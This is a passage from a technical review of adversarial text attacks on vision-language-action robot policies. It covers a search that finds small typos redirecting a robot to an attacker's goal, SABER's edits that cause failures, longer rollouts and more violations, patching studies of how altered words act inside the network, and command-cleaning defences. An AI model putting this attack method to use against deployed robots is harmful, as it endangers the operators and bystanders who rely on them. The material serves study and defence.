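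These conditions rule out "put the bowl on the plate", which names the attacker's goal, and "put the cup on the stove", which changes the object. An attack succeeds only if the final scene satisfies the attacker's goal and not the original one, so it fails if the robot just drops the bowl on the floor.

The search uses the policy's own behaviour as a guide. For a given camera image, the program obtains the actions the policy would take with the original command, with a plain command for the attacker's goal, and with the edited command. Let d_orig and d_goal be the distances from the edited command's actions to those for the original command and the attacker's goal. Both are scaled by the distance between those two sets of actions. The main part of the objective is to minimise

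max(0, d_goal − d_orig + 0.05)

averaged over many images. This is zero once the edited command's actions are closer to those for the attacker's goal by a margin of 0.05. Two further terms favour actions close to the attacker's goal and smaller edits.

The program then runs the most promising commands in complete rollouts and adds the resulting images to its scoring set. These images matter because an edited command can take the arm to places the original never would. On Goal, the full method redirected π0.5 in 95.1% of suitable episodes, compared with 54.8% for a version that scored commands only on images fixed in advance and 11.7% for random edits that met the four conditions.

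An episode is suitable, or "attackable", if the robot completes the original task when given the original command and completes the attacker's task when given a plain command for it. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites.

| Policy | Success with original command, % | Success with plain command for attacker's goal, % | Redirected, % of attackable episodes | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
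| π0.5 | 94.2 | 91.7 | 97.5 | 2.6 |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9 | 92.6 | 96.8 | 2.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 82.9 | 95.6 | 2.4 |
| SmolVLA | 88.8 | 85.4 | 94.7 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 94.8 | 93.9 | 3.8 |
| MolmoAct | 86.6 | 82.1 | 93.4 | 3.1 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 69.4 | 91.8 | 3.7 |
| Octo | 75.1 | 70.8 | 88.6 | 4.2 |
| VLA-0 | 94.7 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 5.4 |

The search redirected every policy in more than four-fifths of its attackable episodes, with an average of 3.4 character edits. The nine policies cover all three kinds of action decoder described earlier and include VLA-0, which writes its actions as ordinary text. The search redirected VLA-0 least often and needed the most edits to do so, but the differences between policies are small. The researchers call the edit counts medians, but they are probably means, because a median of whole numbers can't be 3.7.

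Puthumanaillam and colleagues also tested the attack on a physical SO-100, a small tabletop arm, with versions of π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1 trained on 20 tasks. The search ran on the robot itself, with a person resetting the scene between attempts. They then tried each command 15 times, with the objects starting up to about 3 centimetres and 15 degrees from their usual positions. They report that success on the original tasks collapsed for all three models, but they give no rates in the text. The trials are still informative because they tested each finished command in slightly different scenes, whereas in simulation a command only had to work in the exact episode for which the program had found it.

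### Doubts about the redirection rates

Some of the reported success rates with original commands do not look like new measurements. In all four suites, the rates for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT match those that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 to the decimal. The rates for π0.5 also match published figures from Kim and colleagues, but those figures are for π0, the older model. This does not directly affect the redirection rates, which cover only attackable episodes.

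The success rates for plain commands that state the attacker's goal are harder to reconcile with other work. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT supposedly carried out the attacker's task 97.2% of the time when asked directly. Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their OpenVLA-OFT policy fetched the scene's usual item in 96.4% of rollouts when the instruction named a different one.

The results for π0.5 conflict in a similar way. In Hou and Zhao's experiment it failed all 260 rollouts in which only the destination was new, but here it completed 91.7% of the attacker's tasks. The choice of tasks could explain part of the gap, since an attacker on Goal can pick from nine other tasks that the policy was trained on. The Spatial tasks all share one goal, so this doesn't explain the gap there.

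The reported number of queries for the search is also too low. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report an average of 41.6 policy queries per successful attack on π0.5 on Goal. Their counting rule includes the two rollouts that establish whether an episode is attackable. In tests by Wu and colleagues, π0.5 took an average of 105 steps on Goal tasks with the original commands. It carried out five actions per query in the redirection experiments, so those two rollouts would use about 42 queries before the search began.

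The redirection rate for π0.5 on Goal is 97.9% in one table and 95.1% in two others, and the researchers do not state how many episodes each rate covers. A few well-chosen typos can probably redirect these policies, but the exact percentages need independent replication.

### Why the two attacks differ so much

For π0.5, SABER lowered success by 17 points, while the redirection search reached its goal in 97.5% of attackable episodes. The redirection search had stricter limits on editing and a stricter definition of a successful attack, so neither difference explains why it did better.

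The largest difference is probably the number of attempts. The redirection search works on one fixed episode, with the same objects in the same places, and can run up to 16 rollouts in each of eight rounds. If each edited command had an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n would work is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempted edit has a 2% chance of working, a search that makes 128 independent attempts has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. Real attempts aren't independent, and the chance per attempt should rise as the search learns, but a high success rate for the whole search doesn't mean that a typical edit works. SABER's agent has to edit a command for a task it never trained on, and a single rollout decides whether it succeeded.

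The redirection search also gets much more detailed feedback. It can query the policy with any text and any recorded image and receive the full list of actions, so it can tell which of two unsuccessful edits came closer. During training, SABER's agent gets feedback only on whether each edit made the robot fail, plus a penalty for large edits. It gets no feedback from five of the six policies in the test.

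Restricting the results to attackable episodes matters mainly for weaker policies. OpenVLA completed the attacker's task with a plain command in 69.4% of cases, so at most that share was attackable. Multiplying by the redirection rate in each suite shows that at most about 64% of all cases were redirected, well below the reported 91.8%. The same calculation gives 89% for π0.5, so the restriction explains little of its gap with SABER. Wu and colleagues include rollouts that fail with the original command. Excluding those would raise their average loss from 20.6% to about 22%.

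### Accidental typos and realistic attackers

An accidental typo resembles the random edits much more than the ones the search selects. Random edits redirected π0.5 in 11.7% of attackable episodes, but the high query count for each success suggests that the program tried many edits per episode. A single typo would therefore send the robot to a particular wrong goal much less often than that. It could still make the robot fail in other ways, which the 11.7% doesn't include.

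*LIBERO-MOR* measures the effect of random typos, without any search, by corrupting each character with a probability of 3%, 10% or 24%. In the 25-character command "put the bowl on the stove", that produces an average of 0.75, 2.5 or 6 wrong characters. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 61%, 56% and 42.5% of rollouts at the three levels, compared with 95% for clean commands. But it also scored only about 62% with mild paraphrases, so most of the first drop may have little to do with typos. The 18.5-point fall from the mildest level to the strongest is a better guide to the harm that typos do.

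The redirection experiments used the same public GR00T checkpoint. An average of 2.5 edits redirected it in 96.8% of attackable episodes, while the random typos at the 10% level left it completing more than half of its tasks. The position and choice of the edits evidently matter much more than their number.

Whether a deliberate attack is realistic depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who can type any command can tell the robot to put the bowl on the plate, so they don't need to disguise the command. A disguise is useful when a person or a filter inspects the command first, although a filter that also corrects spelling might undo the edit.

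To repeat the redirection search, an attacker would also need a copy of the policy and a close match to the victim's scene. An attacker can get the policy if its weights are public, but matching the scene is difficult without access to the robot's surroundings. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate what an attacker could do to a locked-down system because they assume query access.

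SABER's setup is closer to that of an outsider who has one attempt at a robot they have never queried. In that setup, about half of the Goal rollouts failed, and the other three suites lost 11 points on average. But its edits were larger and could change the meaning of the command, so a person reading it might notice. Neither group tested whether a small, meaning-preserving edit found on one policy would also work on another.

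## What the changed tokens do inside the network

Puthumanaillam and colleagues found the typo "staove" by testing many edits on the policy, but those tests didn't show why it makes the robot move a bowl to the plate. To investigate, they changed the network's internal vectors while it was computing an action. Other groups used similar methods in 2026 to study synonyms, swapped nouns and missing instructions.

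### Copying a vector from one run into another

The main method is *activation patching*. A program runs the policy on a camera image with the correct command and saves the vector at every position after every layer. It then runs the policy on the same image with the altered command. Finally, it repeats the altered run but replaces one vector, such as the one for "ve" after layer 8, with a saved vector from the correct run, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the predicted action moves back towards the correct one, the replaced vector was responsible for some of the error. Policies that generate actions from noise, such as π0.5, need the same noise in every run, because different noise would itself change the action.

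In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang express the result as

recovery = 1 − d(patched, correct) / d(altered, correct)

where d is the average distance between two predicted actions. Recovery is 1 if the patch fully restores the correct action and 0 if it brings the action no closer. They gave three policies paraphrased commands and patched one whole layer at a time. The best single layer recovered 96.8% of the difference in VLA-Adapter, 31.3% in π0.5 and 10.5% in SmolVLA. VLA-Adapter passes its language features to a separate action network, and the best place to patch was the last block of that network. Replacing only the language features that enter this block raised success with paraphrases from 60% to 96%, so in this policy the patch improved whole rollouts as well as single predictions.

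### The trace of "staove"

Puthumanaillam and colleagues patched π0.5 one token and one layer at a time, using a fixed camera image and averaging over ten random seeds. They measured the change in the first few actions, which the robot carries out before it queries the model again. When they restored the vectors at "st", "a", "o" and "ve", the actions no longer resembled those for the plate. Restoring the vectors at "put" or "bowl" had little effect.

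Part of this result was inevitable, because "put" and "bowl" start with the same embeddings in both commands. But attention in π0.5 runs in both directions, so their vectors could still have differed in later layers. The trace therefore suggests that little of the damage travels through these other words. It also suggests that the later layers did not combine the four pieces into something equivalent to "stove".

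The trace provides less evidence about the tokenizer. The misspelled word is four tokens and "stove" is one, so the result depends on which vector from the correct command goes into each piece. Restoring "stove" reverses both the misspelling and the split, so the trace cannot separate their effects. It also follows only one edit, which the search selected because it worked.

### From an object's name to its location

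Experiments in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) suggest why the destination word matters so much. The researchers made more than 775,000 patches in π0.5 and two other policies, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. Each scene held two objects, such as an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the command asked for one of them. With τ for the gripper's predicted path, they scored each patch as

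E = (τ_patched − τ_original) · (τ_other − τ_original) / |τ_other − τ_original|²

E is 0 if the patch does not move the path towards the other object and 1 if it moves it all the way.

To test whether a noun's vector encodes an object's identity or its location, the researchers took the vector for "banana" from a scene with the banana on the left. They copied it into a run where the command asked for the apple, which was on the left, and the banana was on the right. If the vector had encoded location, the arm would still have gone left. When they copied the vector into early layers, the arm went right, to the banana, so at that stage the noun's vector determined which object the policy selected.

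Deeper in the network, the text vectors encoded the location of the requested object. When two runs had the same command but the objects were swapped, copying these vectors from one run to the other redirected the arm. In π0.5, some of the image-patch vectors also encoded this location.

The action expert got this information from a few neighbouring layers. In π0.5, patching its connection to the most influential layer moved the path a little over 35% of the way to the other object, and patching three neighbouring connections moved it over 70%. The researchers also tested a version of π0.5 on a real robot in which the action expert could read only layers 14 to 16. It completed 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the version that used all 18 layers. The patching results may explain why Yin and Zhang recovered so little from any single layer of π0.5, which they took as a sign that the information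 is spread across many layers.

If "staove" acts on the same pathway, the typo changes which object the early layers select, and the action expert then receives an ordinary location for the wrong object. That would be consistent with the robot moving smoothly to the plate. But these experiments used only correctly spelled commands, 13 pairs of objects and the first image of each episode, so they don't test this directly.

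### Which layers respond to the instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched the action expert itself in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations in the Long suite and changed the instruction in one of five ways:

- a synonym for a noun or verb
- a hypernym, meaning a broader term, such as "fruit" for "apple"
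- a reversed direction, such as "right" for "left"
- the name of an object that was not in the scene
- an empty string

Their measure was the flow-matching loss L, the error of the predicted movement relative to the demonstrated one. Activation patching needs a new run for every vector, so they mostly used a cheaper approximation called *attribution patching*:

effect ≈ (a_correct − a_altered) · ∇L

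Here a is the vector at one place in the network, and the gradient ∇L gives the change in loss for a small change in each entry of a. Two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation are enough to estimate the effect at every layer. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two vectors, which may be far from true when the vectors are very different.

| | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
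| Layers with the largest effects | The first few, around 6, and after 12 | 0 to 10, in an alternating pattern |
| Where reversed directions stood out | Layer 1 | Layers 3, 5 and 7 |
| Word changes with more effect | Verbs | Nouns |
| Correlation with activation patching | 0.09 | 0.95 |

Reversed directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both models. This could mean that the policies responded correctly to the new directions. The loss compares every prediction with the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly turned right instead of left would have a large error. Empty instructions also had strong effects, especially in GR00T's later layers. Synonyms, hypernyms and absent objects had smaller effects, and in GR00T naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym.

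As the last row of the table shows, attribution patching was a good substitute for activation patching in GR00T but was almost unrelated to it in π0.5, which limits what the π0.5 results can show. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave opposite signs. The signs are also hard to interpret. By the paper's formulas, restoring a useful vector should lower the loss and give a negative number, yet Wulff and Cangelosi treat negative values in the late layers as the anomaly.

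Activation patching confirmed that π0.5's early layers respond strongly to the instruction, which seems at odds with the narrow band at layers 14 to 16 in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*. However, the two experiments measured different things, since one tracked the direction of the first reach and the other the prediction error at random moments of a task. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports a third pattern in another policy, with sensitivity to the instruction highest at layer 0 and a smaller rise near layer 17. Evidently, the layers that respond most to the instruction in one policy don't reliably predict which layers will do so in another.

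### Instructions that the robot does not follow

Changing the instruction can alter a network's internal vectors without changing which object the robot picks up. Jiang and colleagues compared behaviour and internal vectors in π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future camera images. They replaced either the object names in the instruction with random nouns such as "volcano", or the whole instruction with a random sentence built from templates such as "Find the … and bring it to the …".

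| Success, % | Goal: correct command | Goal: random nouns | Goal: random sentence | Other suites: correct command | Other suites: random nouns | Other suites: random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 70.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.5 | 75.2 | 4.0 | 96.9 | 92.8 | 55.2 |
| FastWAM | 97.0 | 49.0 | 4.8 | 97.8 | 82.8 | 57.3 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.2 | 61.4 | 12.0 | 98.9 | 87.8 | 68.1 |

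Random sentences did far more harm than random nouns, and both did the most harm on Goal. Random sentences also did more harm than random nouns to all four models on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots.

The noun condition is milder than its name suggests. The program looked for 45 object names, and "stove" is not one of them, so "turn on the stove" should have stayed unchanged. Most of the other Goal commands keep a distinctive verb or a phrase such as "on top of", which could often be enough to tell the ten trained commands apart.

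In a third test, on the Object suite, Jiang and colleagues changed the command to name another item in view. π0.5 went for the original item in 86.5% of trials and for the named one in 13%. The other three models went for the original item in at least 96% of trials and for the named one in less than 2%. π0.5 completed the new task in only 11.5% of trials. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report 96.8% for such direct requests in the same suite, which adds to the doubts about their redirection experiments.

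Jiang and colleagues used an *action lens* to see whether the changed words had any effect inside the network. A policy normally applies its output stage only after the last layer. The lens applies it after every layer, which gives a rough reading of the action computed so far. They calculated the mean squared difference between the readings for the changed and original commands at each layer and noise-removal step, using the same images and starting noise.

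In all four models, random sentences generally changed the readings most, followed by the name of another visible item and then the name of an absent one. The differences tended to grow over the noise-removal steps. Some growth is expected, since each step starts from the output of the last and small differences can accumulate. The analysis used only one successful Object rollout per model. The lens measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a large difference does not mean the arm was turning towards the named item.

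A simple linear classifier could identify the named item almost perfectly from the instruction's internal vectors in π0.5 and GR00T. This is a weak test, because the classifier could succeed just by recognising the item's name in the instruction. However, the result does rule out the explanation that the network had lost the word altogether.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the action through attention. On LIBERO, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% in π0.5 and 19% to 23% in GR00T. They call this weak, but the instruction has far fewer tokens than the images, so each instruction token contributed a good deal.

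The network's internal vectors can almost completely control the arm. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, saved vectors from one task and inserted them into π0.5's action expert while the policy was viewing another task's scene. The robot repeated the first task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They also found that four of the five VLAs they tested gave the instruction less weight than the image whenever the scene revealed the goal. Together with the Object results, these findings suggest that the instruction often has too little influence on the vectors that determine the movement.

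### Synonyms that lead to the right bowl

A policy may also process a changed word well enough to choose the right object and still fail the task. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, studied two Spatial tasks that share one scene. GR00T N1.7 had to move a bowl to the plate, from the stove in one task and from the wooden cabinet in the other. They replaced only the landmark's name in the instruction, "stove" or "wooden cabinet", and counted an approach if the gripper came within 10 centimetres of a bowl.

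| Landmark word | Stove: approached right bowl, % | Stove: completed, % | Cabinet: approached right bowl, % | Cabinet: completed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Synonym (five per landmark) | 95 | 90 | 89 | 68 |
| Made-up word (three per landmark) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The training instructions did not contain the synonyms, so the policy must have learned something about them elsewhere, probably when its language model was trained. A synonym for the other landmark sent the arm to the other bowl in 41 of 50 episodes in one case and all 50 in the other. In the 81 cabinet-task episodes that failed with synonyms, the arm approached the right bowl in 54 and neither bowl in 27. The smaller loss on the stove task could be chance.

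On a third task, GR00T completed 12.8% of episodes when Kurihara and Sunamoto replaced "ramekin" with synonyms, but 70.9% when they replaced it with made-up words. A tokenizer is unlikely to have a single token for a made-up word, so if splitting words into several tokens were the main cause of failure, GR00T should have done worse with the made-up words than with the synonyms.

GR00T has a *connector*, a few layers between the language model and the action generator. Replacing only the vectors for one landmark with those for the other before the connector sent the arm to the other bowl in all 50 episodes of both tasks. The same replacement after the connector redirected the arm in no episodes of one task and one episode of the other. The vectors at that point fall into three groups, for the landmark, the rest of the instruction and the image, and the researchers had to replace two of them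 to redirect most episodes. The connector had apparently spread the information about which bowl to take across many positions.

Patching in the original word's vector before the connector also raised completion for the five worst-performing synonyms, from 158 to 244 of 250 episodes. Kurihara and Sunamoto point out that the fault did not necessarily begin where the repair works. The original word's vector might compensate for a weakness in a later layer.

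They found evidence of such a weakness by copying weights between two fine-tuned policies, one trained with several names for the landmarks and the other with the original instructions. Copying only the first policy's connector into the second raised completion of the cabinet task from about 63% to 98% for synonyms used in neither policy's fine-tuning. Copying all the action generator's other weights instead raised it to about 89%. The tokenizer and language model were the same throughout.

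When Kurihara and Sunamoto blocked the action generator from reading any of the instruction's words after the connector, the policy still completed the stove task in 45 of 50 episodes. When they deleted the landmark phrase from the command itself, it completed none. The policy needed the phrase, but the connector had already copied the information to other positions. For the same reason, the weak effect of patching "put" or "bowl" in the "staove" trace does not prove that π0.5 ignores those words.

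### Testing a random suffix

None of these experiments patched a random suffix, which may well affect the network differently from the typo "staove". The typo damages the name of the destination, while a suffix leaves every word of the command intact. In OpenVLA, a suffix cannot change the vectors for the command's words, so copying those vectors from the clean run would have no effect.

In π0.5, a suffix could alter the vectors for earlier words, and patching could test whether it does. If restoring the vectors for "bowl" and "stove" also restored the action, the suffix would be disrupting the policy in much the same way as the typo. If restoring them made no difference, the cause would probably be something else, perhaps the added tokens or the changed position of the prompt text.

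The suffix's own tokens are harder to patch because they have no counterpart in the clean run. Researchers could instead block attention to them, or replace their vectors with those of familiar words that have the same number of tokens. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT would be a good pair for this test because they share a tokenizer, but only OpenVLA usually fails with a random suffix in simulation.

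## How a changed action becomes a failed task

A typical LIBERO rollout takes between 100 and 350 actions. A robot could start in slightly the wrong direction and still put the bowl on the stove, because the policy can correct its course with each new camera image. But the policy also receives the altered instruction every time it replans, and each new image reflects the altered actions before it.

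### A limit on how far two rollouts can separate

Puthumanaillam and colleagues derive a bound on how these errors add up. They compare the rollout under the altered command with a reference rollout that starts from the same state and completes the attacker's task, such as putting the bowl on the plate. In practice, the reference is the same policy with a plain command for that task. The bound uses two quantities:

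- δ(k) is the distance between the states of the two rollouts at replanning step k.
- ε(k) is the difference between the policy's action with the altered command and the action the reference would take in the same state. That state is the one the altered rollout has actually reached.

The derivation assumes two Lipschitz conditions, each of which limits the change in an output to at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

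1. If two states differ by d and two actions by e, the next states differ by at most L_s·d + L_u·e.
2. In two states that differ by d, the reference's actions differ by at most L_ref·d.

At step k, the actions in the two rollouts can differ for two reasons. The altered command contributes ε(k), and the reference itself would act differently in the two states, by at most L_ref·δ(k). Putting both into the first condition gives

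δ(k+1) ≤ L_s·δ(k) + L_u·(ε(k) + L_ref·δ(k)) = α·δ(k) + L_u·ε(k), with α = L_s + L_u·L_ref

Both rollouts start in the same place, so δ(0) = 0. After three steps,

δ(3) ≤ L_u·(α²·ε(0) + α·ε(1) + ε(2))

and after K steps,

δ(K) ≤ L_u · Σ α^(K−1−k) · ε(k), summed from k = 0 to K − 1

Suppose there are five steps, L_u is 1, and every action is off by 1 cm. The table shows how many centimetres each error can add to the final distance.

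| Step of the error | α = 0.8 | α = 1 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 1 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3.4 | 5 | 7.4 |

When α is above 1, early errors matter more because every later step multiplies them again. The first error passes through four more steps and can roughly double, while the last is not multiplied at all.

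If the altered rollout leaves the bowl close enough to where the reference rollout does, it must also end in the attacker's goal. Suppose the bowl counts as on the plate anywhere within 6 cm of that reference position. With the five errors, the attacker's outcome is then guaranteed at α = 1, but not at α = 1.2. If no position within those 6 cm counts as on the stove, the original task is certain to fail at α = 1.

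The same algebra works with the correct command as the reference, and would then guarantee that a robot whose errors are small enough still completes its own task. Large errors are inconclusive with either reference, because the robot may drift less than the upper bound allows.

### Where the bound stops being useful

π0.5 needs about 21 queries for a Goal task. If α = 1.2 and there is an error of 1 cm at each query, the bound is 2.25 metres, which is farther than a tabletop arm can reach. Puthumanaillam and colleagues give no measured values of α for any robot, so the formula describes how errors could grow but does not predict failure rates.

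The Lipschitz condition also ignores the direction of a correction. Suppose the arm is 1 cm too far to the left and the reference would respond by moving 0.5 cm to the right. This reduces the real error to 0.5 cm, but the calculation allows for 1.5 cm because the condition limits only the size of the response. Visual feedback therefore increases the calculated error even when it prevents the task from failing.

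Contact breaks the smoothness assumption. If a gripper closes a few millimetres short of a bowl's rim, it leaves the bowl on the table instead of lifting it. That small difference in the action produces a difference in the next state too large for any moderate value of L_u to bound. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge this and claim the bound only for stretches of movement where the conditions hold locally. Policies with action tokens have a similar problem, since a slight change inside the network can change which bin the policy chooses.

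More general theory also suggests that small errors can become serious. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors of a policy trained by imitation can grow exponentially with the length of a task, even in control systems that look harmless. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that errors appear to compound less severely when states and actions are discrete. OpenVLA's output is discrete, but the arm and objects it moves are not, so the milder result may not apply. These proofs concern errors left over from training, and nobody has extended them to altered commands.

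In experiments for the first of these papers, carrying out four or eight actions between queries reduced compounding. However, replanning less often did not appear to protect policies against altered text in the redirection experiments. The policies that carried out at least five actions per query were redirected in 93% to 98% of attackable episodes, compared with 92% for OpenVLA and 83% for VLA-0, which both replan after every action. This is weak evidence, because the policies differ in many other ways and the redirection rates are doubtful for reasons already given. But an altered command can evidently redirect a policy that reads it only a few dozen times.

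### Evidence that the disturbance persists

Li and colleagues varied how long the original OpenVLA was given the same wording of an instruction. For each Spatial task, they used the training instruction and three paraphrases. In one condition, they drew one of the four at random and kept it for the whole rollout. In the other, they drew again at every replanning step, which for this policy means before every movement.

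| Instruction | Success, % | Points lost | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training instruction throughout | 85.6 | | |
| One of four, kept for the rollout | 58.4 | 27.2 | 20.4 to 34.0 |
| One of four, redrawn at every step | 66.4 | 19.2 | 13.2 to 25.6 |

On average, both conditions used a paraphrase three-quarters of the time. Success fell eight points further when the wording was kept than when it was redrawn, as one would expect if a bad wording does more harm when it pushes the arm the same way at every step. When the wording changes, a bad one affects one movement, and the next may correct the error or at least push the arm in a different direction. With 250 rollouts per condition, however, an eight-point difference is about the most that chance alone would normally produce. Success still fell 19 points in the redrawn condition, so keeping a single wording explains only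 part of the drop.

OpenVLA-OFT lost less than a point in either condition on the same suite. Its actions changed with the wording, but Li and colleagues found that it almost always recovered on every suite except Goal. Its actions also differed much less between wordings than OpenVLA's, with an average disagreement of 0.024 compared with 0.281 on a scale set by each model's normal range of movement. The comparison is rough because the first figure averages over eight actions and the second covers one.

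An accident during the same project shows how much small, persistent errors in a robot's actions can lower its success rate. Li and colleagues first ran OpenVLA with a modified software library that let words attend to later words as well as earlier ones. The text, tokens and weights were correct, and the actions looked reasonable. But in one comparison using the same image and instruction, the modified and standard libraries produced different bins in three of the seven action dimensions. OpenVLA succeeded in 30% of 20 Spatial rollouts with the modified library, and its success rate rose to 85.6% with the standard one. The tokenizer did not cause this failure, because only the processing of the tokens had changed.

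A search can also find text that consistently pushes the robot towards a particular outcome. Puthumanaillam and colleagues saved the images from a redirected rollout and queried the policy on each image with three commands, using the same starting noise: the original, the altered one and a plain command for the attacker's task. Over most of the rollout, the altered command produced actions closer to those for the attacker's task than to those for the original command. This was clearest when the two tasks required very different movements, such as when the arm had to turn towards either the plate or the stove.

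This goes further than earlier work by Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), who found suffixes that made OpenVLA repeat a chosen low-level action as the images changed. Putting a bowl on a plate requires reaching, grasping, lifting, carrying and releasing, so the altered text has to produce different actions at different times. A typo can therefore act as a stable command for another task. However, the search selects for typos that do this, and an accidental typo may not.

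### Failed rollouts that look competent

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that π0.5 usually fails by carrying out a familiar task. Its movements rarely become erratic, although they should in most failures if errors simply piled up. They changed instructions or scenes so that the robot usually had to do something new, then labelled its behaviour in 381 rollouts. The robot repeated the original task in 52%, carried out another task from its training in 15%, followed the changed requirement at least approximately in 27%, and moved with no coherence in only 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the rollouts and largely agreed about which ones followed a familiar behaviour.

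When an instruction contains a typo or a random suffix, repeating the original task would be a success, so the comparable failures are switches to another task and incoherent movements. Switches were almost four times as common. This fits what Kim, Kim and colleagues found, that in most failures under paraphrase the robot follows a path far from the correct one. The pattern may not hold for every kind of text, because Chen and colleagues did not test gibberish.

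Visual feedback continued to guide the arm after the robot had chosen the wrong object. In nine rollouts, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm went to the object that now stood in the target's old place and adjusted to its shifted position, although the instruction named the other object. A changed command may therefore cause most errors at the few moments when the policy selects an object or destination, after which the control loop steers the arm accurately to the wrong place.

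Another of their experiments removed that feedback. At every query on the Object suite, they replaced π0.5's internal representation of the current image and instruction with a fixed one from the start of a different task. The robot finished nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of the 200 unaltered ones, but it never completed either task. The fixed representation could draw the arm towards another object, but finishing a task required up-to-date images.

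### Longer rollouts and more violations

Task failure is only one measure of the harm. Wu and colleagues also tested the versions of SABER's agent that they had trained to prolong rollouts or cause constraint violations. They define violations as collisions, movements past a joint's limit, excessive force and abnormally large actions. The table shows averages per rollout over the same six policies as before.

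| Suite | Actions, original command | Actions, edited | Violations, original command | Violations, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 127.0 | 248.0 | 601.4 | 637.5 |
| Object | 148.5 | 210.0 | 685.4 | 680.1 |
| Goal | 104.1 | 263.0 | 271.5 | 703.7 |
| Long | 355.2 | 408.3 | 912.8 | 1,269.1 |
| Average | 183.7 | 282.3 | 617.8 | 822.6 |

Edits meant to lengthen rollouts made them 54% longer on average, and edits meant to cause violations increased violations by 33%. These edits changed 122 and 64 characters respectively, compared with 13 for edits meant to cause failure.

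The rollouts may be longer largely because more of them fail. A LIBERO rollout normally ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one continues to the time limit. In a Spatial test by Li and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT's successes took a median of 13 queries and its failures took 28, which is about the number needed to reach the limit of 220 actions. Any edit that causes failures therefore raises the average length, even if successful rollouts take no longer than before.

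Wu and colleagues give neither the time limit nor the success rates for these runs. The limit must have been higher than usual, because GR00T-N1.5 averaged 514.7 actions on Spatial. No average exceeds 520, the usual limit for Long, so they may have used that limit for every suite. In that case, nearly all of GR00T's Spatial rollouts reached the limit or came very close to it. GR00T alone accounts for more than half of the increase on Spatial. On Goal, failures in 38% of rollouts would explain the whole increase, which is plausible because SABER's failure attacks caused about 49% of rollouts to fail on that suite.

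Violations also accumulate with time. With the original commands, the policies made about 2.6 violations per action on Goal. At that rate, a rollout would need about 270 actions to reach the 704 violations recorded with the edited commands. The runs aimed at longer execution averaged 263 actions, so the edited commands may have kept the robot moving for longer without making its movements rougher. Violations per action would test this, but the published results do not include the length of the runs aimed at causing violations. The measure must also include many minor events, since robots that nearly always succeeded still averaged more than 600 violations per rollout.

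Goal and Long account for almost all of the rise. The average fell slightly on Object, and violations fell in seven of the 24 combinations of policy and suite. InternVLA-M1 had the largest drop, from 476 violations to 130 on Spatial. Violations fell from 551 to 326 for π0 on the same suite, and from 919 to 778 for GR00T on Long. Wu and colleagues suggest that an edited instruction can occasionally lead to safer or more efficient behaviour. However, a robot that hesitates or never reaches the object would also have fewer collisions, so fewer violations don't necessarily mean that the robot worked more carefully.

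## Defences applied while the robot runs

An operator who cannot retrain a policy can clean the typed command before it reaches the tokenizer, query the policy with several wordings of it, or adjust the policy's output actions. Most tests of these methods use LIBERO, whose short, fixed list of tasks makes some of the methods look more practical than they are.

### Cleaning the command

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tried five cleaning steps against their own redirection attack, using π0.5 on the Goal suite. In the table, "clean success retained" is the share of its usual success that the policy keeps when a cleaning step is running and there is no attack.

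| Cleaning step | What it does | Clean success retained, % | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 95.1 |
| Unicode normalisation | Converts full-width and other unusual characters to plain ones | 99.7 | 92.4 |
| Whitespace normalisation | Reduces tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces to single spaces | 99.4 | 83.7 |
| Punctuation removal | Turns "st.ove!!!" into "stove" | 98.6 | 58.3 |
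| Spelling correction | Replaces an unknown word with the nearest known one | 96.9 | 31.8 |
| Nearest known task | Replaces the whole command with one from a fixed list | 94.2 | 7.4 |

The spelling corrector has a vocabulary of the robot's verbs, objects and places, plus common function words. It replaces an unknown word with the nearest entry if there is only one nearest entry and it is within one or two character edits, depending on the word's length. It corrects "staove" to "stove" but can miss "st@ove", because the program splits the word at the symbol and neither "st" nor "ove" is close enough to "stove".

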